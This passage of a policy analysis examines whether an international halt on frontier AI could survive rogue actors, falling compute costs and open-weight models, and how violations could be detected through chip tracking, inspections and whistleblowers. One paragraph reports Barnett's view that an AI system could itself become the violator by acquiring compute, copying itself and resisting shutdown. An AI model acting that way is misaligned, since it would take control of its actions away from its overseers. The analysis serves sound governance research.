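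Finally, limiting missiles cost the superpowers little income and even saved them money. Limiting frontier AI would cost both countries a great deal, so their leaders would need to be more afraid than those who signed the arms treaties, or expect more from cooperation. Finke assumes that governments ready to negotiate such a limit would fear AI about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He notes that leading AI figures in both countries signed a 2023 statement comparing the two risks. But the presidents would have to share that fear, and they have shown little sign of it so far. Trump has said AI "may be too super" and Xi has said humans must stay in control, but neither has offered to slow his own country's development.

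## Whether one rogue actor is enough

Even if both major powers kept an agreement, many smaller actors could still break it. How much this matters depends on whether a single violation could cause all the harm the agreement was meant to prevent, and on how many actors are capable of such a violation.

### How violations add up

A public good is a benefit that reaches everyone, whether or not they helped produce it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had usually treated its total supply as the sum of individual contributions, and described two alternatives. For a weakest-link good, the total is the smallest contribution. If every family on a low island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. For a best-shot good, the total is the largest contribution. If several countries build rockets to deflect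 an asteroid, only the best rocket matters. Contributions of 2, 5 and 8 therefore give a total of 15 if the good is additive, 2 if it is weakest-link and 8 if it is best-shot.

Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* divides global problems in much the same way, and also has a chapter on mutual restraint, where states agree on what they ought not to do. An AI safety regime consists mostly of restraint, and the effects of restraint can combine in any of these ways. A review of *Why Cooperate?* points out that the world can limit climate change without Monaco and Montenegro, because they emit so little. But Monaco's cooperation would be essential if a laboratory there were about to release a lethal virus.

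Few real cases fit these types exactly. Cornes (2007) treats weakest-link and best-shot goods as extremes, with "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods between them. With a weaker-link good, the smallest contributions matter most, but larger ones still count. The harms people expect from AI lie at different points on this range.

| Harm | How violations combine | If a regime stops nine violators in ten |
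|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled superintelligence | Close to weakest-link: one system could endanger everyone | The harm is undiminished if the tenth succeeds |
| Engineered pandemic | Weaker-link: one release can spread worldwide, but several would be worse | Much of the harm may remain |
| Cyberattacks and fraud | Mostly additive | Most of the harm disappears |
| Abusive or deceptive images | Additive | About nine tenths of the harm disappears |

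For superintelligence, the premise that one rogue actor is enough is partly a matter of definition. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so losing control of one such system is enough. A sceptic has to argue that a violator would fail to build superintelligence or would keep control of it.

Pandemics differ because countries can partly protect themselves. A country that detects an outbreak early and vaccinates quickly will suffer less than its neighbours. A second pathogen would add to the damage done by the first. The harm from cyberattacks depends on more than their number, because one attack on a power grid could do as much harm as thousands of ordinary ones.

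A single violator could cause a catastrophe but is not certain to. Suppose that each attempt to build a superintelligence has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Ten attempts would then carry a combined risk of about 65%. A regime that stopped nine of them would cut the risk to 10%, even though safety from superintelligence is close to a weakest-link good. A regime that misses one violator is worthless only if that violator is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

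Weakest-link goods also have the advantage of discouraging free riding. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that people would free ride least when the smallest contribution sets the total and most when the largest does, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. But players in an experiment can learn how their contributions combine, while governments and companies disagree about whether one careless AI developer endangers everyone.

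### When the most optimistic actor decides

Such disagreement can cause harm even when everybody means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who can each take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each wants to act only if it would benefit the world, but may misjudge the benefit. A harmful action will happen if even one of them overestimates its benefit enough to go ahead, which becomes more likely as the number of people grows. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

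Let *p* be the chance that any one actor mistakenly goes ahead. The chance that an actor holds back is then 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* actors hold back, if they decide independently, is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In one of their examples, the true value of an action is −1 and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that somebody acts is 29% with two people, about 50% with four, and 82% with ten.

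Bostrom and colleagues use the hydrogen bomb as one of their historical cases. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each had kept the secret. The staff of The Progressive, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that secrecy kept the public from scrutinising nuclear policy. The governments' restraint could not prevent publication, though Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publication did harm.

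A person who knows about the curse can correct for it by asking what it would mean to be the only one in favour. In another of the paper's examples, someone acting alone should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero. With two people, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. This advice could help companies that are each deciding whether to publish a powerful model, but it would not restrain an actor who does not care about the common good.

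The same arithmetic applies when any one actor can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues mention a treaty that takes effect only after every signatory ratifies it. If 190 states had to ratify, and each had an independent 1% chance of refusing, the treaty would have only a 15% chance of coming into force. An agreement can avoid this by taking effect among the states that are willing to join, but non-parties then remain a risk.

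*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, objects that people acting alone have often done great good, as Ignaz Semmelweis did when he urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues admit that more conformity might not have improved history. The essay adds that people generally understand the harms of technologies that need caution, such as weapons, so well-meaning loners are a minor factor. This argument is less convincing for AI, because the people who build it disagree widely about how dangerous it is. Some build it even though they think it is dangerous. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him.

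### How many actors

The formula does not depend on the actors' motives, so *p* can also cover greed, ambition and malice. The following table gives the chance that at least one actor defects.

| Chance that each actor defects | 2 actors | 5 actors | 20 actors | 190 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% | 17% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 18% | 85% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 64% | Over 99% |

If each actor has a 1% chance of defecting, an agreement that depends on 190 actors complying will probably fail, and one that depends on five will probably hold. Making each actor ten times less likely to defect reduces the risk about as much as cutting the number of actors tenfold. But controlling the number of capable actors is more useful, because nobody can measure how likely a government or a sect is to defy an agreement, while states can at least try to limit how many actors have the means to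 do so.

These figures assume that the actors decide independently. Real governments read the same research and respond to the same accidents, so their decisions are likely to move together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world comes to doubt the danger. If it does, each state has a 10% chance of defecting, and otherwise none defects. Each state's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance of at least one defection among 190 states is now about 10% instead of 85%, because states defect only if the world doubts the danger. Among five states, the chance falls only from 5% to 4%. With many actors, the simple formula may therefore greatly overstate the risk. It can also understate the risk if one defection persuades others to follow.

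The risk of defection grows with time as well as with the number of actors. If the 1% is each actor's chance of defecting per year, there is a 39% chance that at least one of five capable actors would defect within ten years and a 63% chance within twenty. States maintaining a halt for decades would need to expect attempts and be able to stop them. If other states stopped nine attempts in ten, the chance of a successful one within twenty years would fall from 63% to about 10%.

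### Who has the means

Breaking a strict agreement is much easier than causing the harm it is meant to prevent. Most states and thousands of companies could afford the $50 million worth of chips needed to break the MIRI draft's training limit in about a week. But DeepSeek-V3 exceeded that limit without causing a catastrophe. The number that belongs in the formula is how many actors could build something catastrophic. That number is certainly far smaller, but nobody knows how small because the resources and skills required are unknown.

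Most small states have neither the chips nor the researchers to work at the frontier. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that a rogue state with little compute would need many years of research into better algorithms to offset the advantage of a coalition that controls the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to such research. A secret programme would therefore be hard to staff, but a few experts who moved to a non-party could make a big difference there. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that most AI chips are in American data centres but that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. That absolute number matters to a regime because a dangerous training run would need the same number of chips however many existed elsewhere.

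Leading companies have the skills, chips and money to be the most capable actors after the American and Chinese governments. They are also the easiest to find, and nearly all are under American or Chinese jurisdiction. A company in a state outside the agreement would be harder to control. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that it would have a strong incentive to get as close to superintelligence as it could, because it would keep the profits if it succeeded and bear little of the damage if it failed. So far, though, no company outside the United States and China seems able to match the leaders, and one that tried would need large numbers of chips from suppliers the coalition could control.

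Criminal and extremist groups have the weakest record. Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese sect, ran the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered, according to Bleek in *CNS Issue Brief*. In 1990 it made large amounts of botulinum toxin and sprayed it from trucks near American bases, the Imperial Palace and the Japanese parliament. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, crude production had left the toxin harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 the sect released anthrax over a neighbourhood, where some pets and birds died and residents complained of the smell, but no people were injured. The sect did more harm with chemical weapons. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders (2016) in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological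 Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concludes that mass-casualty bioterrorism must be considerably harder than many people claim, since the sect failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, led a long study of the sect, *Aum Shinrikyo* (CNAS, 2011). In Danzig's view, biological weapons demand more hands-on skill than chemical ones. A trained chemist can make a nerve agent by following a recipe, he argues, but growing bacteria takes a feel for the work that comes only from doing it (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

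Aum Shinrikyo's case supports those who doubt that a small group could cause a global catastrophe. It is less reassuring about the future, because repeated failure did not deter the sect, and a capable AI system might provide the help it most lacked, which was working out why a culture had died or a spray had failed. Training an AI model also takes both published methods and practical skill. Outsiders can repeat the methods and quickly see on a computer whether they have worked, but getting beyond the frontier takes experience that few people have.

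Insiders need much less because they can take what others have already developed. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch firm that served the uranium enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs home and led the enrichment programme that helped Pakistan build its bomb. From the late 1980s, his network sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a warhead design, but it still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003, after the United States and its allies had seized a shipment. The designs were of little use without engineers and factories. Khan himself had a state's backing, and the customers with stronger programmes gained more from what he sold.

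Stolen AI models would be more useful to a buyer like Libya, because a thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished product and need only suitable chips to run it. Barnett says that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Ordinary training also leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and a dishonest developer could extract them more easily than an outside thief could. He argues that once a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove to other states that it has deleted every copy, even if it has.

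### How the bar falls

The limits on chips and compute should leave few actors able to train a new model. The MIRI draft allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. Each chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in the draft's standard 16-bit number format. At an average of 40% of that speed, 16 chips would perform about 2×10^23 operations a year and take five years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24. (Scher and colleagues get two years by assuming a faster 8-bit format and 50% use.) Few people would run the same chips on one model for five years, since something better would probably appear before they finished.

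But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as researchers find better algorithms. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today will take a fifth of that in about 18 months, and 16 chips could then train it within a year. To keep the same protection, the regime would have to lower its chip limit at the same rate, from 16 to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find. Barnett expects control through compute to become infeasible if one consumer chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

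Estimates of the actual rate vary a lot. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines several. One, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with an uncertainty range of 1.8 to 6.3. Another is based on the falling price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. After allowing for cheaper hardware, it is a 3.2-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two-fold to six-fold, and Barnett cites estimates as high as 60-fold.

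The table below shows when sixteen H100s could train a model within a year at different rates, for a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today and one that takes a hundred times more.

| Efficiency gain per year | Takes 10^24 FLOP today | Takes 10^26 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | After about 4 years | After about 15 years |
| 2.7-fold | After 1.6 years | After 6.3 years |
| 3-fold | After 1.5 years | After 5.7 years |
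| 6-fold | After 11 months | After 3.5 years |
| 60-fold | After 5 months | After 1.5 years |

Part of the spread comes from different ways of measuring. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tracked how much more capable models became each year with the same amount of training compute. Its results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

The gains from better algorithms also seem to depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that efficiency at 10^16 FLOP may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000-fold and a 32-fold improvement in hardware over such a period. But even a small rogue actor could train at a scale where the gains have been much larger. Sixteen H100s perform 10^16 operations in about two seconds, and a year of training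 on them would use about twenty million times that much compute.

The same paper attributes 72% of the measured progress, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer that current language models are based on. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress at once. Another discovery on that scale would shorten the five-year run on sixteen chips to about eight months. It would also come with little warning, whereas a steady threefold improvement would at least give governments time to see that their limits were becoming too loose.

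These rates might not continue under an agreement. They come from an industry that shares many of its methods and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has increased the compute in its largest training runs about fivefold a year. A strict agreement would stop those runs and restrict research into better algorithms. A small group working in secret would lose most of these advantages and would almost certainly progress more slowly, though nobody has measured by how much.

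Better efficiency also brings only known capabilities within reach. If governments stopped frontier development at a safe level, a rogue actor who caught up would have a safe model, and would have to go further alone to build a dangerous one. The table therefore shows when small actors could reproduce a model that somebody had already built, but not when they could build a superintelligence, because nobody knows how much compute that would take.

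A rogue actor could also link several small clusters instead of waiting. Five unmonitored clusters of sixteen chips each, worth about $2.5 million in total, could perform 10^24 operations in a year at today's efficiency. Spreading a training run over separate sites is slower and technically harder, but Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods.

### Published models

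Open-weight models let a rogue actor skip most of the training. Anyone who has downloaded one can remove its safeguards, and neither the developer nor a later agreement can take the copy back. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly published. They accept that an international agreement could not stop people from using these.

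The draft's cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training is meant to prevent large modifications, but the limit on chips does little to enforce it. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilization would reach 10^23 FLOP in six months, or in less than eleven weeks on the faster assumptions of Scher and colleagues. An unmonitored cluster could therefore break the limit on further training within a year, even if it would need years to break the limit on new training.

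The same cluster is also big enough to run the largest published models. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, and sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total. If a catastrophically dangerous model were published, the number of capable actors could jump from a handful to everyone with half a million dollars to spend on chips. If 1,000 such owners each had a 0.1% chance of misusing it, the chance of at least one misuse would be 63%. Companies that rent out chips would increase the number of capable actors further unless they checked what their customers were running.

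Chinese companies release some of the strongest open-weight models, including the DeepSeek models, and trail the American frontier by about seven months on average. Open-weight models are therefore probably only months behind the best models, though the lag varies with each release. If the lag stayed this short, the public would have any dangerous capability within months of the first company to develop it, unless developers stopped publishing their models before then. The later an agreement was signed, the more capable the models already in circulation would be.

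The decision to publish a model is a case of the unilateralist's curse. If five developers have equally dangerous models and four keep them private, the fifth can still give everyone access to one, perhaps in the sincere belief that openness is worth the risk. But a regime could be very effective at this stage, because it would need to restrain only a few well-known developers before release, instead of thousands of users afterwards.

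Barnett adds that a model could itself become the rogue actor. A system able to obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and resist being shut down would no longer depend on a human to violate the agreement. He does not think every such system would be dangerous, but shutting down a dangerous one could be extraordinarily difficult.

### What a delay is worth

Supporters of an agreement can concede all this and still argue that an incomplete one would gain time, perhaps the couple of years that Scher and colleagues expect from a halt by the United States and China alone. Outsiders could catch up sooner by studying published models or hiring experienced researchers, and theft could bring them to the frontier in a day. But the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could make the delay much longer by denying outsiders new chips, since their existing chips would wear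 out and become obsolete. The team admits that a pause without global coverage cannot fully remove the risk.

Delay also has a drawback, because it changes who is in front. The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that under a partial halt the most careful developers slow down while the reckless continue. If the halt then collapsed, the world might reach superintelligence two years later than it otherwise would, but with somebody worse in control. The leaders could avoid this by resuming their own work before an outsider overtook them. Scher and colleagues expect that governments may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

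Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how people use the time, which is mainly meant for research into controlling AI systems more capable than their makers. Such research is close to a best-shot good, because one successful method would be enough if its discoverers shared it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint international project for this research, with exceptional computing resources and access to advanced models. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone. To encourage states to take part, it would let members own or license commercially valuable discoveries.

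But Harrison and Hirshleifer found that people free ride most on best-shot goods. During a halt, each government might leave safety research to the others. An agreement that banned dangerous training without paying for safety research could end after two years with everyone knowing little more than before. Researchers would also need permission to study fairly capable models, and the MIRI draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations.

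Even a successful method would protect the world only if those who built powerful AI used it. A reckless developer could ignore it to save time or money, and the weakest-link problem would return. The method would help most if it was cheap enough for everyone to adopt, or if careful developers could use it to build systems that protected others from careless developers. Scher and colleagues therefore ask for more than a technical solution before the halt ends. Their suggested conditions include a several-year record of solved alignment problems, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a development project under global monitoring.

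A delay would help against pandemics and cyberattacks even without such a breakthrough. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, speed up vaccine production and repair software before the tools of attack became widely available, and each of these measures would reduce the damage a violator could do. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can always keep up, since some attacks take few resources and are very hard to guard against. They add that even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a while. A delay is most useful where that advantage is temporary, because it could cover the period while defences are incomplete.

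*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hopes for a halt of about eighty years, roughly the time since the invention of the atomic bomb, rather than a couple of years. It argues that a coalition of major powers could deter even a leader who did not understand the danger. This may be true of governments, which have territory and citizens to lose. But an eighty-year halt would also have to stop a sect that welcomes the end of the world, or an employee who thinks the danger is imaginary, and the argument is much less reassuring about them.

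## Detecting a violation in time

Before other states can stop a violator, they have to discover what it is doing, and they have to discover it early enough. Breakout time is the time a violator needs from starting forbidden work to obtaining the forbidden capability. Some of it passes before anyone notices. The rest is warning time, in which the others must respond. An agreement can therefore prevent the harm only if

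detection time + response time < breakout time.

Governments applied this standard to Iran. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, the Obama administration estimated that Iran needed two to three months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stocks so that this would take at least a year. Even if inspectors missed a violation for several months, other governments would have time to act.

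### How fast a violator could move

A state that has just acquired chips must build somewhere to run them, which takes four to twelve months according to the figures Finke considered for his notice period. Suppose training then takes three months, and other states notice the project two months after it begins.

| Starting point | Construction | Training | Breakout time | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
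| Chips but no data centre, gigawatt site | 12 months | 3 months | 15 months | 13 months |
| Chips but no data centre, fastest construction so far | 4 months | 3 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| Chips in a working data centre | None | 3 months | 3 months | 1 month |

The United States and China already have working data centres, so each would need to catch the other within days or weeks.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their draft. If governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because people could no longer use today's AI systems, and they rely on close monitoring instead. Their draft also lets the Executive Council cap annual chip production so that no party can stockpile chips before withdrawing.

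Breakout time also depends on what the violator wants to build. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, working at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours. Nobody could stop a breach that quick, but a model trained with that much compute is not necessarily dangerous. If a catastrophic model took a thousand times as much, the same cluster would need almost ten months. A low limit therefore gives more warning, though nobody knows how much more.

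### Four checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 interviews with experts, divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must establish that:

- the work a developer declares is the work its chips really did
- this work follows the rules
- declared data centres do no large undeclared work on the side
- nobody has a large data centre or collection of chips that is missing from the declarations

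A rational cheat will commit the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations of each of three kinds but only 40% of a fourth, the regime's chance of catching such a cheat is about 40%. In the earlier example of two powers in a prisoner's dilemma, a chance that low made cheating worthwhile.

Using several methods to check for the same violation makes detection more likely. If three methods each have a 50% chance of revealing a hidden data centre, and they fail independently, at least one will reveal it 87.5% of the time. But they may not fail independently, because a state that takes great care to hide a building will probably choose its staff carefully too.

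Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods: security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think states could eventually make all six work, but in mid-2025 many of the technical ones had not been built or seriously tested. Their analysis also covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, while the MIRI draft tries to control much smaller ones.

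### Counting chips

The supply of AI chips is unusually easy to monitor. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a small number of factories could record each chip and follow it to a declared data centre. Under the draft, owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had confirmed its destruction. Inspectors did similar work under the INF Treaty, watching the gates of former missile factories, where they could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, large vehicles as they left.

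Inspecting data centres needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an early survey of the field, noted that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers were learning to train one model across several sites. They also discussed chips that would report their own location, but thought these would need better protection against tampering.

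Factory inspections miss the chips that companies sold before monitoring began. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. The MIRI draft gives each state 120 days to find and register its existing clusters, using sales records, compulsory reporting and police powers. If states accounted for 99% of four million chips, 40,000 would still be missing. Inspections would also be difficult in China, which is developing its own supply chain, because inspectors would need access to factories that Beijing considers vital to its security.

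### Finding hidden data centres

Large data centres are easy to spot because of their size and power use. Satellites can photograph the buildings and detect their heat. The next table gives a rough judgement by Scher and colleagues of how easily others could find sites of different sizes. It also shows how long each site would need for a training run, again at 40% of the chips' 16-bit speed.

| H100s at the site | How easily others could find it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
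|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Probably, with intelligence services | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | Perhaps with great difficulty | 10 months | 80 years |

A site small enough to hide would train models slowly. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could break the draft's limit within a month, but a training run a hundred times larger would take it eight years. This is strong evidence against the premise that nobody could detect a secret frontier project in time, at least while such projects need so much compute.

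The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Companies built most existing data centres with no reason to hide them, so the fact that these are easy to find is little evidence that a site designed by a state to be secret would be. Several small sites might work together, and better algorithms would reduce the compute they needed. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to indefinitely prevent violations that involve a fixed amount of compute. They see verification as a way to watch the frontier while society prepares defences against what will later spread.

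A state that suspects a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approved it, the host would have 24 hours to admit inspectors, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search anyone leaving. That would be fast enough even if a breakout took only three months. But the United States and China both have vetoes, so neither could inspect the other this way without the other's consent.

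### What monitored chips are doing

A declared data centre may still do forbidden work. Inspectors can rule this out by having the owner switch the chips off and checking that they stay off. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear sites in a similar way, using more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. The MIRI draft requires owners to power down their chips wherever other checks are not good enough. This would work today, but the owners would lose the use of very expensive equipment.

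A less costly method limits the connections between chips. With current techniques, training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but only slow ones to the outside. The group could run existing models but could not efficiently join a large training run. They thought engineers could limit connections this way with minor changes to existing technology, provided inspectors had physical access. The method would lose much of its value if researchers found ways to train with less communication, which is one reason the MIRI draft would ban that research.

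Inspectors could also check a developer's own account of what its chips had done. A computer that both sides trusted would repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared work to see whether the results matched, and power meters would show whether that work explained all the computing that had taken place. Small violations could escape notice because no measurement is exact. If the meters at a site with 100,000 chips were accurate to within 5%, the work of 5,000 chips could be in doubt, and 5,000 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about six days. At a site with 2,000 chips, the same meters would leave only 100 in doubt. The method is therefore better at ruling out a huge training run than at enforcing a limit as low as MIRI's.

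In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed the sensors, the trusted computers, the tests for false records and network taps as open problems. Network taps are devices that would record a random sample of the data passing between chips. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart had estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor within two years and then fit it to existing chips.

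Features inside the chips could reveal the most, since a chip could sign a record of every job it ran. Nvidia, Huawei and others have built or announced some of the necessary functions, and the UK AI Security Institute used such functions in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. But security researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the protections of leading chip companies, and a government trying to do the same would have far greater resources as well as physical possession of the chips. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

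In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such features over the previous year and thought good ones were two to five years away, which means late 2027 to late 2030. An agreement signed before then would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, slow cables and switched-off chips.

All these methods detect training better than they detect misuse of a finished model. A data centre that runs a permitted model to answer customers' questions may also be using it to design a better one. Scher and colleagues thought the systems of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but expected monitoring to become harder, perhaps impossible, as models improved.

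### Forbidden research

The MIRI draft's ban on research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train is much harder to verify than its limits on chips. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, but a few people with ordinary computers may be able to develop a promising idea. The banned research is also hard to tell apart from work the draft permits, such as developing AI for medical diagnosis, which can use much of the same mathematics. Officials would have to decide case by case what counted as restricted, and a government accused of cheating could often claim that it had interpreted the rule differently.

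Scher and colleagues propose watching the thousands or tens of thousands of people who could do this research. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 listed 470 contributors, and the DeepSeek-V3 paper has 199 authors. Governments would interview such people, track where they worked, and place American and Chinese auditors in organisations whose work was close to what the agreement prohibits.

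Interviewing 5,000 people twice a year would take about 40 interviews each working day, which two large governments could manage. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and interviewing all of them as often would take about 560 a day. Millions more have at least a basic technical knowledge of AI. The plan would be much more practical if the next important idea came from the few hundred people at the centre of the field than if it came from somebody further out.

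Inspectors would also look for signs of banned research in AI training that remained legal. Training runs above 10^22 operations could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had broken the research ban. This check would reveal a discovery only after someone used it on a monitored computer.

Many AI researchers would lose their work under the MIRI draft, and a country outside the agreement might try to hire them. Governments could make secret work less tempting by offering researchers other jobs. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects.

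These measures could probably expose a large secret programme, because foreign intelligence services would notice if dozens of prominent researchers stopped publishing and changed employers. They are much less likely to expose a small one, and Scher and colleagues admit that an attempt to develop a different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers with common hardware. Better AI systems would weaken the plan further, since a violator could use them to replace some of the experts it could not recruit.

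### Openness and secrecy

Inspectors who look closely enough to find violations may also learn secrets that have nothing to do with compliance. A data centre can hold model weights, training methods, customers' data and military work. Chatham House, as noted earlier, says China cannot accept outside access to training processes and weights. Similarly, the United States rejected a proposed verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention because the system might expose companies' secrets, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

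Part of the MIRI draft is open to this objection. Any training run above 10^22 operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and the developer would have to let inspectors see all its code and data. They could not take any data away, but they could remember what they read. For the most sensitive sites, the draft proposes more automated checks and less access for foreigners. This could protect military secrets, but it would also make those sites the most attractive places to cheat.

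Checking a complete halt to training requires less disclosure than checking compliance with safety rules. An inspector can confirm that chips are switched off, or that the cables connecting them are too slow for training, without seeing any model. But to check that a model has passed a safety test, someone has to run the test on the real model. A ban on large training runs may therefore be easier to verify than milder rules about how developers train and use their models, even though governments would find the ban much harder to accept.

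Where inspectors must examine a model, Baker and colleagues suggest controlling what information they can take away. The inspecting side would supply and secure a small group of computers, while the inspected side would guard the room and everything that left it. The computers would run the agreed tests on the secret model and release only a short answer, such as pass or fail. To guard against hidden spying equipment, both sides would use identical monitoring devices with published designs and take apart a random sample of them. This could work in principle, but the inspected government would be risking its most valuable secrets on a new system and would probably want years of trials first.

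Rivals could run those trials together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as one of the more suitable subjects for joint research. It cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons came into force.

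States can also rely on their own intelligence services, which do not need permission to enter a data centre. The MIRI draft forbids parties from interfering with each other's satellites and other remote sensors, or deliberately hiding things from them. It would also give the United States and China everything that the coalition's inspectors learned. But a government often cannot publish its evidence without exposing how it got it, so the United States might be certain that China was cheating and still fail to convince anyone else.

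Whistleblowers are another source of evidence. The draft promises them anonymity, protection from retaliation, and asylum for themselves and their families. The previous section showed that defection becomes likely when many actors decide independently, and the same arithmetic makes a large secret project likely to be reported. If each of 199 people on the project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 86%. With ten people it would be about 10%. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation, but that their success depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are.

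### False alarms and doubtful evidence

Inspectors will seldom find clear proof. Suppose they monitor 500 data centres, each with a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm in any month. They would then have about 60 false alarms a year, or about 600 for each real violation if violations occurred once in ten years. The MIRI draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so inspectors would have to resolve most alarms another way.

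Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond in steps, asking for an explanation, investigating a particular point, and demanding closer monitoring before they ask for a temporary shutdown. Under the MIRI draft, an accused state must reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. These deadlines are short because each step uses up warning time. A government that wanted to cheat could still gain weeks by giving plausible but incomplete answers.

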